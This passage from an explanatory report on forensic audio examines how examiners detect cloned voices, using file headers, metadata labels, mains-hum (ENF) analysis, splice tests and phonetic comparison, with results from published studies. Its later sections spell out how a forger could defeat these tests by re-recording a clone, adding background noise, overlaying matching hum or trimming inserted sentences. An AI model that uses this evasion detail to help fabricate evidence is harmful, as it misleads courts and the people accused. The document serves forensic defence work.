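The spectrum may help too. KugelAudio, a speech synthesis service, generates audio at 24,000 samples a second and resamples it to other rates on request. Resampling doesn't add higher frequencies, so such a file can have 44,100 samples a second and still contain almost nothing above 12,000 Hz. An exemplar from a recorder that samples at 44,100 would normally contain higher frequencies, though heavy compression may remove them. This clue will probably become less useful, since newer models such as ZONOS3-Mini handle 44,100 samples a second.

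The sample values are less informative. A model computes each sample and the software rounds it at the end, so a 16-bit clone's samples should be spread across the available levels much as a good recorder's are. A clone has no recording circuit to add a DC offset, but many genuine recorders filter the offset out, so an average near zero is weak evidence either way.

Some services now label their output. Noel (2026), in *AI content metadata now embedded in Audioform output*, announced that every file from Audioform contains a metadata tag that reads "This audiofile contains elements produced by AI." Such a tag, in a file that supposedly came straight from a phone, would be the most direct evidence of synthesis that a container can hold. But the tag is only text, and anyone could add it to discredit a genuine recording, so an examiner should ask the service whether it has a record of the file's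 identifier.

A missing label is very weak evidence that a recording is not AI-generated. Deepdub's *Content Credentials* explains that the dubbing company puts signed provenance records into its finished dubs but not into audio from its text-to-speech interface, which often has no header to hold them. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images*, platforms, editing tools and file conversions can sometimes remove such metadata, and ElevenLabs hopes to reattach records to audio that has lost them. A forger who runs a freely available model on a home computer uses no service that would add a label.

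A mismatch between a file and the device said to have recorded it is strong evidence against the account of the recording's origin, but much weaker evidence of synthesis. An honest person who trims ten seconds of silence from a genuine recording and saves it in Audition produces the same mismatch. The examiner can report that the file is inconsistent with an original from that device, and should list trimming and conversion alongside cloning as possible reasons.

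### A clone forwarded through a messaging app

Many questioned recordings reach a laboratory through WhatsApp or a similar app, which weakens the file tests. In *File Structure Analysis of Media Files Transmitted and Received Over WhatsApp*, Risemberg, Grigoras and Smith (2021) sent hundreds of image and audio files through WhatsApp by different methods and from different devices, and compared the received files with the originals. They propose that WhatsApp leaves its own metadata and compression traces in each file, which an examiner can later recognise. They also modelled WhatsApp's audio compression so that others could identify it.

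So an examiner can often tell that a file went through WhatsApp, but the traces that show this replace evidence of the file's earlier history. *Authentication and integrity of smartphone videos through multimedia container structure analysis* (2024) tabulates the container tags in videos that had passed through various platforms. Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram, Twitter and Tumblr all left the same main tags, whichever phone had shot the video. WhatsApp and Telegram left tags nearly identical to each other. Phone audio often uses the same family of containers, so a similar result is likely, though the tags may differ.

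A genuine voice recording and a clone would both have WhatsApp's header and compression after being forwarded through WhatsApp, so the likelihood ratio for finding these features in a questioned file is close to 1. The new compression may also hide an earlier one, and with it any sign that the sound began as an MP3 from a synthesis service.

The finding can still contradict a party's account. If someone swears they copied the file directly from their own phone's recorder, WhatsApp's traces show that this is wrong, though the error may be innocent. If they say the recording arrived as a message, the traces are to be expected. The examiner then needs the sender's phone, where an earlier version of the file may survive, and can repeat the other tests on that version. This is a problem for an honest recipient, who may have no access to that phone.

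### A clone re-recorded on the claimed device

The hardest case is a clone that somebody re-recorded on the claimed phone. No published experiment appears to have run the file tests on such recordings, so any conclusion about them has to be inferred from how the tests work. The closest data come from *Replay attacks against audio deepfake detection*, by Resemble AI, which sells voice synthesis and detection. To test detectors, the company re-recorded real and synthetic speech with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, but it did not examine headers, quantization or DC offset. A laboratory could run the missing experiment with a few phones and a modest set of clones.

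When a phone re-records a clone, its recording app writes its usual header, with the right model, software version and time of the re-recording. Its converter sets the quantization, its circuits produce their usual DC offset, and its encoder compresses the sound once, on an unbroken grid. If the clone started out as an MP3, the old block grid will almost certainly be gone, because the examiner can find it only by lining up exactly with the old samples, and the phone has taken a new set. The temporary files and logs that Park and colleagues found so useful will correctly show that the app made a recording.

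SWGDE recommends using file structure, format, spectrum, DC offset and mains hum to link a recording to a particular recorder. Here these features should correctly link the file to the phone. If the Olympus had recorded synthetic speech from a loudspeaker, the examiner would have reached the same, equally accurate conclusion about the file.

Two weak points remain. The clock time in the header has to match the time of the alleged conversation, so if a party claims that a call took place at 4 p.m. on a Tuesday, an examiner can compare the file with the call log. The average spectrum may also show that the voices passed through a loudspeaker, or that they contain nothing above 12,000 Hz while the room noise does. Either finding would be suspicious in a recording of two people supposedly talking across a table, but expected in a recording of a telephone call on speakerphone.

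### How much a match is worth

A match with the claimed device is still some evidence against cloning, because it rules out a forger who exported a file and did nothing more to it. Let *r* be the probability that somebody who used a clone would have re-recorded it on the claimed device. Assume that a genuine recording always matches, that a re-recorded clone always matches, and that an exported clone never does. The probability of a match is then 1 if the recording is genuine and *r* if it is a clone, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a genuine recording is 1/*r*.

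The match is ten times as probable for a genuine recording as for a clone if one forger in ten would re-record, but only twice as probable if half would. No laboratory test measures *r*, the proportion who would re-record, because it depends on the forger's skill and how much scrutiny they expected. Forgers will seldom have trouble getting access to the phone, since the party who offers a recording usually owns the device that supposedly made it. An examiner can avoid guessing *r* by reporting separately that the match is strong evidence against an exported clone and almost no evidence against a re-recorded one.

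The other findings divide up as follows.

| Finding | Weight on whether the speech is synthetic |
|---|---|
| A synthesis service's label, which the service confirms | Strong evidence for synthesis of at least part of the audio |
| Header or format does not fit the claimed device | Strong against the account, weak for synthesis, since trimming or conversion has the same effect |
| No energy above a limit that exemplars exceed | Weak for synthesis; telephone audio and heavy compression also do this |
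| Traces of two compressions | Little, because genuine recordings that people re-save also have them |
| A break in the block grid or a jump in DC offset | Some evidence for a partial clone, but an ordinary edit explains it equally well |
| An unbroken block grid or a steady DC offset | None against a complete clone |
| A messaging app's header and compression | None |
| No label | Almost none |

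## Can background sound, mains hum and edit marks expose a clone?

Whole-file tests reveal little about a clone re-recorded on the right phone, but the sound may still not match the account of how the recording was made. Examiners also check particular moments in a recording for signs such as a word that begins too abruptly, an echo that changes between two sentences, or a mains hum that skips. These tests work best against cloning when the file still contains some genuine recording to compare with the synthetic part.

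### Listening, waveform and power

An examiner starts by playing the recording repeatedly, which SWGDE calls critical listening. This is rarely conclusive, but it shows the examiner where to measure. An odd noise may come from faulty equipment or from somebody stopping, restarting or editing the recording. For instance, a refrigerator's hum might vanish mid-sentence and return two seconds later.

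The examiner then looks at those places on the waveform and the spectrogram, and plots the signal's power, the average energy in successive short frames. Power plots are good at exposing inserted silence. A pause in a real conversation is never quite silent, because the microphone picks up the room and the recorder adds hiss, so the power drops only to a steady noise floor. Inserted digital zeros fall far below that floor.

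A clone straight from the software may have unusually clean pauses, but a genuine call through a noise-suppressing headset may have them too. SWGDE notes that mechanical failure and compression can also leave gaps. The examiner needs test recordings from the claimed device to know what pauses normally look like in its recordings.

### Jumps between neighbouring samples

At a butt splice, where nobody has smoothed the join, the waveform usually jumps. Suppose a 16-bit file contains these seven samples in a row:

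1,200, 1,260, 1,310, 1,350, −840, −790, −745

Subtracting each sample from the next gives 60, 50, 40, −2,190, 50 and 45. The fourth difference is about 36 times the size of the next largest, and a program that searches for the largest differences will flag it. A listener may hear a click there.

Ordinary speech also contains jumps. A loud "s" can easily contain an 8,000 Hz component with an amplitude of 1,000, which at 44,100 samples a second may change by nearly 1,080 from one sample to the next. The examiner therefore has to compare a suspicious jump with the sound around it.

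A splice is easy to hide with a short cross-fade, which fades one piece out while fading the other in. *Splices and Edit Detection*, a set of university lecture notes from DSU Digital Sound Design, compares two ways of deleting the same 0.4 seconds from a recording: a butt splice and a 2-millisecond cross-fade. The butt splice leaves a jump of 2,190 between neighbouring sample values. The cross-fade spreads that jump over 88 samples, or about 25 per sample, which is less than the ordinary differences between samples in the example. SWGDE claims only that splice detection finds "some crude edits".

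### Background noise and room echo

A cross-fade smooths the join, but the sound on either side may still have been recorded in two different places. In a room, each sound reaches the microphone directly and then as reflections from the walls, called reverberation, which die away over a fraction of a second. If a forger takes a word recorded close to a microphone in a carpeted bedroom and inserts it into a conversation recorded in a tiled kitchen, the inserted word has almost no echo, and the echo of the last genuine word before it may break off short. The lecture notes give this kind of insertion as an example, and Rumsey (2017), in *Forensic Audio*, noted a new authentication method based on reverberation.

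The steady background can also reveal an edit. The noise floor may rise or fall abruptly at a join, and a continuous sound such as traffic or a fan may sound different. Cloning weakens this test more than it weakens the echo test for an ordinary insertion, because some systems reproduce the acoustic surroundings of the speech they imitate. A forger who clones a voice from the questioned conversation itself may therefore get a synthetic sentence whose room acoustics roughly match the rest of the recording.

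### How mains hum can date a recording

The most elaborate of these tests uses the electric network frequency (ENF). A grid's frequency drifts slightly below its nominal 50 or 60 Hz when demand exceeds supply, and above it when supply exceeds demand. These fluctuations are unpredictable but nearly the same everywhere on one grid at any moment, so a long enough stretch of them can work as a time stamp. Mainland Britain has its own grid, and SWGDE's *Electric Network Frequency Discussion Paper* lists three major ones in the United States.

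To read the time stamp, the examiner first isolates the hum by keeping only a narrow band around 50 or 60 Hz, or around a harmonic (a whole multiple of that frequency). The 50 Hz band is often empty. Hua, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Robust ENF Estimation Based on Harmonic Enhancement and Maximum Weight Clique*, point out that many recorders cut off frequencies below 100 Hz, and that many smartphone apps do so without telling the user. Examiners on a 50 Hz grid therefore often use the harmonic at 100 Hz, where the fluctuations are also twice as large.

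Next, the examiner estimates how the hum's frequency changes over time. Software divides the recording into overlapping windows and finds the strongest frequency in each with a Fourier transform, which measures the energy at evenly spaced frequencies. The spacing is one divided by the window's length, so a 20-second window gives steps of 0.05 Hz. This is too coarse, because the Central China grid's frequency typically strays only about 0.02 Hz from its average, according to the figures Hua and colleagues use.

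Interpolation recovers finer detail. The software fits a parabola through the tallest point of the spectrum and its two neighbours. If their heights are α, β and γ from left to right, the true peak lies

½ (α − γ) / (α − 2β + γ)

steps from the middle point. With heights of 80, 100 and 90, the answer is one sixth of a step, or about 0.008 Hz. If the middle point is at 100 Hz, the harmonic is at 100.008 Hz and the mains frequency was about 50.004 Hz. A longer window would give finer steps, but it would also average away the changes the examiner wants to follow.

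The window then moves forward, usually one second at a time, and each step gives one frequency value. The examiner slides this series along a reference database of the grid's recorded frequency and scores every position. One score is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the two series at each second. The best match has the smallest error. The other score is the correlation, which is high when the two series rise and fall together. Correlation ignores a constant difference between them, which is useful when a recorder's clock runs slightly fast and shifts every value by the same amount.

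Some position in the database will always score best, even if the recording comes from another grid or from a time the database doesn't cover. SWGDE wants examiners to allow for this. It also warns that daily habits make the hum at noon on one day resemble the hum at noon on another, which could bias a comparison.

### Breaks in the hum

Hum can also expose an edit without any database. At 50 Hz, each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. If somebody removes a passage, the hum after the cut resumes at a different point in its cycle, unless the passage lasted a whole number of cycles. Examiners call this a phase jump. Deleting 0.405 seconds removes 20 and a quarter cycles, so the hum jumps by a quarter of a cycle. But the 0.4-second deletion in the lecture notes removes exactly 20 cycles at 50 Hz, or 24 at 60 Hz, and leaves no jump on either grid. About one random cut in 18 leaves a jump of less than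 10 degrees.

Detecting edits requires much shorter recordings than dating a recording does. *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier research on both. Three studies of tampering without a reference database used recordings of 19 to 35 seconds, while most of the dating studies used more than ten minutes.

### How often the hum gives an answer

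Hua, Wang and colleagues measured how often dating succeeds. They took random segments from their records of the Central China grid, added noise and tried to find each segment's place again, counting a match within ten seconds as correct. These are their results when the hum was 25 decibels weaker than the noise, which means it had about a 300th of the noise's power:

| Length of the recording | Stretch of reference data searched | Correct matches |
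|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 70% |
| 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 20% |
| 1 minute | 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 minutes | Up to about 3 weeks | About 90% |
| 8 minutes or more | 1,000 times the recording's length | 100% |

With hum 30 decibels below the noise, matching failed at every length. These figures are close to best-case, since the segments came from the reference data itself and no recorder, speech or compression had disturbed them. Even without noise, a ten-minute segment correlated at 0.9 or more with about 200 places in a week of data, though some of those were probably the right place shifted by a few seconds. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence by itself, and the examiner has to show that no other time fits nearly as well.

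Real recordings are harder because many have no usable hum. Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, tested a public set of 130 audio recordings that Hua's group made around a university campus, in places such as offices, libraries and streets. The usual Fourier method gave a usable trace for 10 per cent of them, and a newer method did so for 38 per cent.

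Where Wyton and Rehman could recover the hum, they separated true claimed times from false ones perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.0 (0.5 is guessing). In those cases they could also find an unknown recording time to within about a second in 24 hours of reference data. Across all 40 test cases, the area under the curve fell to 0.774.

Battery-powered recorders pick up mains hum only when they are close to mains wiring or appliances, and the hum's strength falls with the square of the distance. Moving the recorder can ruin the signal, and speech is usually much louder than the hum. Sharing platforms weaken the hum further when they compress a file. A traditional telephone line also removes most sound below about 300 Hz, including the hum's strongest harmonics.

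The reference data may be missing too. According to Wyton and Rehman, public records exist for the United Kingdom and continental Europe, American data are hard to get, and China publishes none. The recording in the Delhi case lasts about 12 minutes, which is long enough for matching if it contains hum, but the laboratory would still need a record of the Indian grid's frequency from the day of the alleged call.

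Wyton and Rehman also trained a small neural network to recognise hum that was missing, unnaturally steady, on the wrong grid, or broken by a phase jump or a splice. It wrongly rejected about 7 per cent of genuine audio from sources not used in training. It classified 99 per cent of the simulated test audio correctly, but every fake was clean speech with artificial hum or no hum added. The 99 per cent figure therefore measures how well the network recognises faulty hum and does not show how well it would detect the output of a cloning system.

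### What a cloning system does with hum

Molly Schutten and Amelia Gully, then at the University of York, ran an exploratory experiment on that output and described it in the IAFPA abstracts for 2025. They recorded two women and a man in a quiet room in the UK, both reading aloud and speaking spontaneously, with one microphone close to the speaker and another on the desk. They then prepared three versions of the material:

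- Recorded hum: the original recordings, some of which had picked up hum from the mains.
- No hum: the same recordings after filters had removed 50, 100 and 150 Hz.
- Archive hum: the filtered recordings with hum from archive recordings mixed in.

Schutten and Gully used voice conversion, so each fake needed two recordings, a source for the words and a target for the voice to imitate. One woman was always the target, and the other woman and the man were the sources. The researchers tried several systems but reported results for one, ElevenLabs' Instant Voice Clone, which they accessed in August 2024. They used the first 50 seconds of each recording.

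The fake contained hum-like content whenever the target's recording contained hum, whether or not the source's recording did. It contained none when only the source's recording had hum. The source speaker's sex, the type of speech and the microphone did not affect this pattern. The system seems to have treated the hum as part of how the target sounds and generated it along with her voice.

The fakes reproduced mains hum poorly. Real hum is a very thin line on a spectrogram, but the hum in the fakes covered a wider band of frequencies, and Schutten and Gully judged it unsuitable for ordinary ENF analysis. Its level was often unstable, with the hum dropping in and out more abruptly than real hum would. In some cases the target's recording had hum only at 100 Hz, but the fake also had it at about 50 Hz. They assume the model had learned from its training data that the two occur together.

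This is a promising lead for examiners, particularly the extra 50 Hz line, which no recorder would add to a copy. But the evidence is limited to three speakers, one target voice and one commercial system as it stood in 2024. Schutten and Gully had not yet quantified how wide or unstable the false hum was, so examiners have no threshold to apply and no error rate to report. They did not test text-to-speech, and the abstract describes no tests after compression or re-recording. Newer systems may copy hum better, or filter it out before cloning.

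The finding means that an examiner who sees a line near 50 Hz on a spectrogram cannot conclude that a microphone picked it up from the mains. Video has a similar problem, because mains-powered lights flicker at twice the grid's frequency. In *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026), the strength of the flicker line separated genuine from generated clips no better than guessing. The cause in video is the frame rate, so the result is not direct evidence about audio.

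### Why missing hum proves little

A failure to find hum is only weak evidence of a clone, because examiners often fail to recover it from genuine recordings too. Suppose that clones never contained usable hum, since a decoder has no wiring near it. An examiner using the newer method would still find no hum in 62 per cent of genuine recordings like those from the campus. The likelihood ratio in favour of a clone would be 1 divided by 0.62, or about 1.6. With the older method it would be about 1.1. Clones of targets recorded near mains wiring may contain something hum-like, which would lower these values further.

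Missing hum matters more when the recording should contain it. If a party says the file came from a desktop recorder plugged into the wall, and every exemplar from that recorder contains strong hum, a file without hum contradicts the account. The hum could still be missing for other reasons, such as software that filtered out the low frequencies afterwards.

### One synthetic sentence in a genuine recording

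In a partial clone, the examiner can compare the synthetic passage with genuine sound on both sides. If a forger replaces a two-second sentence with a synthetic one that lasts 2.305 seconds, the genuine hum after it arrives 0.305 seconds late. At 50 Hz that delay is 15 and a quarter cycles, so the hum after the insertion is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the hum before it. The examiner can detect this even if the synthetic sentence contains no hum, because a 0.02 Hz drift in the mains frequency shifts the hum by only about a twentieth of a cycle over a gap that short.

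The forger can avoid the mismatch by trimming the false sentence to exactly two seconds. The sentence would still need its own hum that joins smoothly at both ends, which is harder to arrange. If the cloning system produces hum-like sound, its unstable level may expose it. Its extra frequency width probably won't, because a two-second passage limits frequency resolution to half a hertz, and any hum looks wide at that resolution.

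When a cloned passage is inserted into a recording, examiners can run noise, echo and butt-splice tests at both joins, where there may also be a break in the compression grid. Several independent signs at the same moment are good evidence that somebody altered the recording there, but they fit an ordinary edit just as well as a partial clone. Some detectors look for synthetic speech within the passage itself, regardless of its edges.

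### A complete clone

A fully synthetic recording has no genuine sound that the fake parts could fail to match, and it has no joins if the software generated it in one pass. A long conversation is more likely to contain detectable edits, because a forger will probably generate each speaker's lines separately and arrange them in an editing program. The joins then fall in the pauses, where they are easiest to hide, but the examiner can check whether the background sound and echo stay the same from line to line.

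Edit tests often give clean results, which makes those results easy to misread. In a study of Chinese courts, Cao and Li counted 953 authentication examinations in 497 judgments. Of the examinations, 875 concerned whether the recording was intact. In 65 per cent of those 875, the expert found "no evidence of editing", and in another 26 per cent the expert confirmed that the recording was unedited. A recording that was entirely and competently cloned could receive either conclusion.

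### Added or re-recorded background

A forger can also give the whole file one continuous background. Suppose the genuine parts of a partial clone have a noise floor at −60 decibels and the synthetic sentence has one at −75. The 15-decibel step is obvious on a power plot. If the forger mixes steady noise at −50 decibels into the entire file, the step shrinks to about 0.4 decibels. The added noise may look suspicious, but many genuine recordings are noisy.

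Playing the clone aloud and re-recording it works even better. The new recording has real room noise, real echo, an unbroken noise floor and, if there is mains wiring nearby, real hum. The loudspeaker and microphone also soften any butt splice in the clone.

If a clone has been re-recorded, the hum may help the examiner date the re-recording. If someone claims that a conversation took place in March and the hum matches an afternoon in September, the claim is wrong. The examiner may also find two hums. SWGDE notes that a duplicate can contain one from the original recording and one from the copying system, and a clone with hum-like content could end up with something similar if it is replayed near mains wiring. None of this works if the forger re-records the clone first and then claims that the conversation happened at that time.

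A forger can also add hum that matches a chosen time, so *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) goes too far in calling ENF traces "virtually impossible to forge". SWGDE warned years ago that anyone with access to the reference data could overlay a matching signal on a recording, and asked whether restricting access would help when people can record the hum from their own wall sockets. Schutten and Gully removed one hum and mixed in another to prepare their test material. Wyton and Rehman acknowledge that their reference matching does not cover a forger who adds genuine hum from the right grid and time.

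## Can a forensic phonetician tell a cloned voice from a real one?

Re-recording a clone does not change its pronunciation, so forensic phoneticians, who analyse speech for courts and police, can look for mistakes in the speech itself. They sometimes find them, especially with several minutes of speech and a good reference recording. But the published tests are small, and most rely heavily on clones from one company, ElevenLabs. None is large enough to show how often a phonetician would mistake a genuine recording for a clone.

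### What the examiner compares

The examiner compares the same features in the questioned recording and a reference recording, much as in ordinary speaker comparison. For the London and York project, Bartle and colleagues chose features ranging from vowels to breathing, and a cloning system can get each one wrong for a different reason.

Vowels are the easiest sounds to measure, because their formants show roughly where the tongue was. *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first formant falls as the tongue rises, and the second rises as the tongue moves forward. Suppose a man's "ah" has a second formant near 1,100 Hz in the reference recording and near 1,300 Hz in the questioned one. A jury can follow the explanation that his tongue would have had to sit further forward in the questioned recording.

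Yang and colleagues also suggest that a model might miss such details because developers train it to keep its average error low over many sounds, so it tends towards the average voice and smooths away personal habits. It may also pronounce common words consistently but slip into another accent on rare ones, so surnames and village names are worth listening to closely.

*Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a study in which fakes either pulled vowels towards a neutral position or had physically implausible formant widths. *PhonemeDF* (2026) reviews work that found some of the clearest deviations in diphthongs, the gliding vowels in words such as "now", and in fricatives such as "s" and "f". A telephone line cuts off much of the sound of a fricative, so fricatives are a weaker clue in a recorded call.

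Sounds also change where words meet. Many English speakers say something close to "tem pounds" for "ten pounds" and drop the "t" in "last week". A model may pronounce each word too carefully or run words together in a way the real speaker does not.

A model can copy a speaker's average pitch fairly easily, since that is a single number. The rise and fall of pitch over a sentence is harder to copy, because it depends on what the speaker means and what has just been said. *Classical Machine Learning Baselines for Deepfake Audio Detection on the Fake-or-Real Dataset* (2026) found that the synthetic speech often had flatter pitch contours than the real speech. The dataset dates from 2019, and current systems are much more expressive.

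Voice quality is the character that the vocal folds give a voice, such as creaky, breathy or hoarse. One measure of it, jitter, is the average difference in length between one vibration of the vocal folds and the next. If four successive vibrations last 8.00, 8.05, 7.98 and 8.03 milliseconds, the average difference is 0.057 milliseconds, or about 0.7 per cent of a vibration. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) explains that a living speaker's vibrations are never perfectly regular. It uses jitter alongside shimmer, the corresponding variation in loudness, and the ratio of tone to noise in the voice. In the Fake-or-Real data, the jitter of synthetic voices was often too regular, but shimmer did not separate synthetic voices from real ones.

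An examiner can learn more from where a speaker uses a certain voice quality than from its average level. Some people regularly have a creaky voice at the end of a phrase, and Yang and colleagues point out that current generators have no explicit control over such habits.

Telephone recordings make voice quality hard to use. In IAFPA's 2026 abstracts, Michael Jessen and Canan Konrat of Germany's federal criminal police summarise one of their earlier studies, which measured the voice quality of 23 men in telephone calls from real cases. Most of the measures had equal error rates above 30 per cent when used to tell the men apart. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common, and guessing gives 50 per cent. They tested no clones, but measures that are this poor at telling different men apart are unlikely to distinguish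 a man's voice from a good clone of it.

The last group of features is pauses, breaths and hesitations. A person has to breathe, usually every few seconds in conversation, while a model places breaths wherever its training makes them likely. Forty seconds of fluent speech without an audible breath would be odd, unless a headset's noise suppression removed the breaths. People also hesitate in characteristic ways, some with "um" and others with "uh", and often before a difficult word. A script for text-to-speech contains no hesitations unless the forger writes them in. Voice conversion produces natural-sounding hesitations, but they are the impostor's rather than those of the person being imitated.

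A disputed telephone call gives the examiner more to check, because people in conversation interrupt each other, talk at once and repair misunderstandings. A forger who generates each side separately has to fake all of that by hand. In a study also in the 2026 abstracts, Ben Gibb-Reid, Jessica Wormald and Vincent Hughes of the University of York include these patterns among the features an examiner could check, along with grammar and word choice.

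### One expert and 300 older samples

*Spoofed Samples*, by Brown, Fairclough and Kirchhübel, reports the first test of a phonetician on a large set of fakes. One experienced forensic phonetician judged 300 short samples, some genuine and some fake. Half came from the 2015 edition and half from the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a series of contests for systems that detect fake speech, so the material is now outdated.

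They deliberately chose difficult fakes, taking from each edition the text-to-speech method and the voice conversion method that had caused automatic systems the most trouble. The most difficult of these had raised the EER of a speaker verification system, the kind of software a bank uses to check a caller's voice, to 57.73 per cent. A rate above 50 per cent means the software tended to score the fakes as a better match for the target than the target's own speech.

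*Spoofed speech from the perspective of a forensic phonetician* (Kirchhübel and Brown, 2022) describes a phonetician's assessment of spoofed speech samples. One speech synthesis method stood out because its samples had many characteristics of natural speech. But the phonetician had no trouble with methods that had been difficult for automatic systems in earlier work.

This mismatch can arise because verification software measures how closely a sample resembles the target's voice. A buzzing, mangled sentence can still resemble it closely, but a phonetician hears the buzz at once. Software designed to detect synthetic speech may also rely on cues other than those a phonetician would use. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, found that three detectors with similar performance relied on different cues, including stretches without speech.

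There is a case for using both an expert and a machine, since each may catch what the other misses. The evidence for this is one expert's judgments of systems from 2019 or earlier, which generated speech quite differently from today's. The one method whose speech sounded natural is a better guide to current clones than the methods whose speech was recognizably fake.

### Accents that do not belong to the speaker

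The York group has the most useful recent evidence on particular speech sounds. *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, by Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes, uses recordings of 16 people describing routes on a map, describing a picture and reading aloud. There were four speakers each of southern standard British, Yorkshire, Scottish and Hong Kong English. The researchers cloned every voice with ElevenLabs, which they chose because a forger needs no special skill to use it.

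Gibb-Reid, Wormald and Hughes reported their first results in July 2026. They made each clone from two to six minutes of speech and used the clone for both text-to-speech and voice conversion. One Yorkshireman from outside the group of sixteen supplied the speech for all the conversions.

The conversions kept the Yorkshireman's pronunciation, including how he treated "r" after a vowel. Many Scots pronounce the "r" in "car", while most people in England do not, though they often insert an "r" between vowels, so that "law and order" sounds like "law-r-and order". The real Scottish and Hong Kong speakers pronounced some of the "r"s in words like "car" and never inserted extra ones. Their converted voices pronounced fewer of those "r"s and inserted many extra ones.

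The vowels followed the same pattern. Southern English speakers use different vowels in "trap" and "bath", while Yorkshire speakers use the same vowel in both. After conversion, the southern voices had the same vowel in both words, as in the Yorkshire man's original speech.

Text-to-speech came closer to the real speakers but drifted towards a standard accent, either southern British or American. Yorkshire clones had different vowels in "trap" and "bath", and in "foot" and "strut", while the real speakers used the same vowel within each pair. Some Scottish and Hong Kong clones acquired the extra "r". The researchers also noticed unnatural shifts in pitch and oddities in the formants and the joins between words.

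These errors are easy to describe to a court. The error in conversion has an obvious cause and an obvious remedy, which is to find an impostor with the right accent. In the same volume of abstracts, Hope McVean of Lancaster University describes using ElevenLabs to convert voices within and across two accents, West Yorkshire and standard southern British. She asked 212 listeners whether each result was the same speaker as a reference voice. They said yes more often when the impostor and the target shared an accent. A similar voice quality also made a yes more likely, even when the accents differed.

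Even a forger who does not know that accent matters will often have the right one if they come from the target's family or workplace. The text-to-speech error does not depend on the forger's accent, so it may be a more useful clue. But the evidence for it comes from only four speakers per accent and one company's system.

### Measuring one vowel at a time

Yang and colleagues quantified the idea using recordings of six American English speakers, three women and three men. The recordings of four speakers came from YouTube interviews, often years apart, and those of the other two came from public collections of clean read speech. The researchers used two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Parrot AI, to generate more than 250 synthetic sentences per speaker.

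For each speaker, the researchers fitted one statistical model to formant values from real speech and another to values from the fakes. A vowel's likelihood ratio is its probability under the first model divided by its probability under the second. They did the same for three long-term measures often used in speaker comparison, including the overall distributions of pitch and of formant values. As a control, they also fitted both models to genuine speech from the same person.

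These are the equal error rates, in per cent, for four of the speakers. AM and NH are interviewees, and the other two names refer to the public collections.

| Speaker | Real or fake: vowel in "foot" | Real or fake: next-best vowel | Real or fake: long-term formants | Real or fake: long-term pitch | Control (both real): vowel in "foot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 4.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 36.1 | 17.6 |
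| NH | 7.5 | 17.4 | 30.6 | 37.6 | 28.3 |
| LJ Speech | 11.1 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 42.0 | 22.2 |
| M-AILABS | 15.1 | 19.7 | 28.2 | 42.1 | 23.1 |

The single vowel distinguished cloned voices from real ones far better than the long-term measures did. For one speaker, the clone matched the long-term formants almost perfectly but still put the "ah" vowel in the wrong place, so an examiner who relied on the long-term measures would have found nothing wrong.

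The averages were also a poor guide in work by Linda Gerlach, Amaia Sagasti and Anil Alexander of Oxford Wave Research, which sells speaker comparison and deepfake detection software. They cloned the voices of seven British English speakers with Qwen3-TTS. In the 2026 IAFPA abstracts, they show one speaker whose real and cloned long-term formants overlap so much that the samples are hard to tell apart.

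The result for "foot" warrants some caution because Yang and colleagues tested many vowels and then listed the two that worked best for each speaker, whereas an examiner has to choose which vowels to trust before seeing how they perform. The second-best vowel was much weaker and was not the same for every speaker. "Foot" is a reasonable first choice because it ranked first for all four speakers, but the result still needs confirming on new speakers and other cloning systems.

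The control column matters more for casework. The error rate for separating two sets of genuine speech from the same person was between 17.6 and 28.3 per cent. It would be near 50 per cent if a person's vowels were the same in every recording, so genuine recordings of one person differ noticeably. Age, mood, the microphone or the listener might account for the differences. The fakes differed more, which is the paper's main argument, but an examiner with a single reference recording cannot tell how much difference is normal for that person. Several reference recordings from different occasions would help.

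The method also needs a lot of speech. Yang and colleagues suggest about ten minutes of continuous speech from the questioned recording and a similar amount of genuine speech. The alleged caller in the 12-minute Delhi recording may well speak for less than ten minutes. Somebody must also transcribe the speech and check where software has marked the start and end of each sound. This is slow, and it is harder with noisy recordings or less well-studied languages. Yang and colleagues did not test telephone speech.

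### How ordinary listeners do

An expert's judgment is useful only if it is more accurate than an untrained listener's. In the largest test of untrained listeners, Müller and Choong (2026, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*) ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about whether clips were real or fake. The fakes came from 138 synthesis systems. Players correctly identified 71.2 per cent of the fakes and 64.1 per cent of the real clips, but only 61.3 per cent of the fakes from commercial services.

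On these figures, a listener's verdict of "fake" is weak evidence. Players called 71.2 per cent of fake clips fake, but also 35.9 per cent of real ones, so the verdict is about twice as probable if the clip is fake as if it is real. For commercial clones the ratio falls to about 1.7.

In a similar game in 2021, players got 72.7 per cent of real clips right. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. That is plausible, but two of the three collections that supplied the real clips in 2026 appeared after the earlier study, so the newer clips may have been harder. Players also expect fakes, which a juror may not. In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, 54 Spanish and Japanese listeners were right 59.11 per cent of the time and did better on genuine voices than on synthetic ones.

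Practice helps a little. In Müller and Choong's game, where players learned the right answer after every clip, accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent among people who had played more than 15, and then levelled off. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment with English and Mandarin speech in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand made only a slight difference.

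Listeners may also rely on the wrong cues. Jun Liu, Leah Bradshaw and Eleanor Chodroff asked 40 people to rate 16 AI voices after telling them that every voice was synthetic. According to their abstract for the 2026 conference, the listeners still applied old accent stereotypes, finding Yorkshire voices the most trustworthy and southern British voices the most professional. Their comments suggested that they judged how human a voice was by its performance and paid little attention to faults in the audio. A witness who says that a recording "just sounds real" may also be judging the performance.

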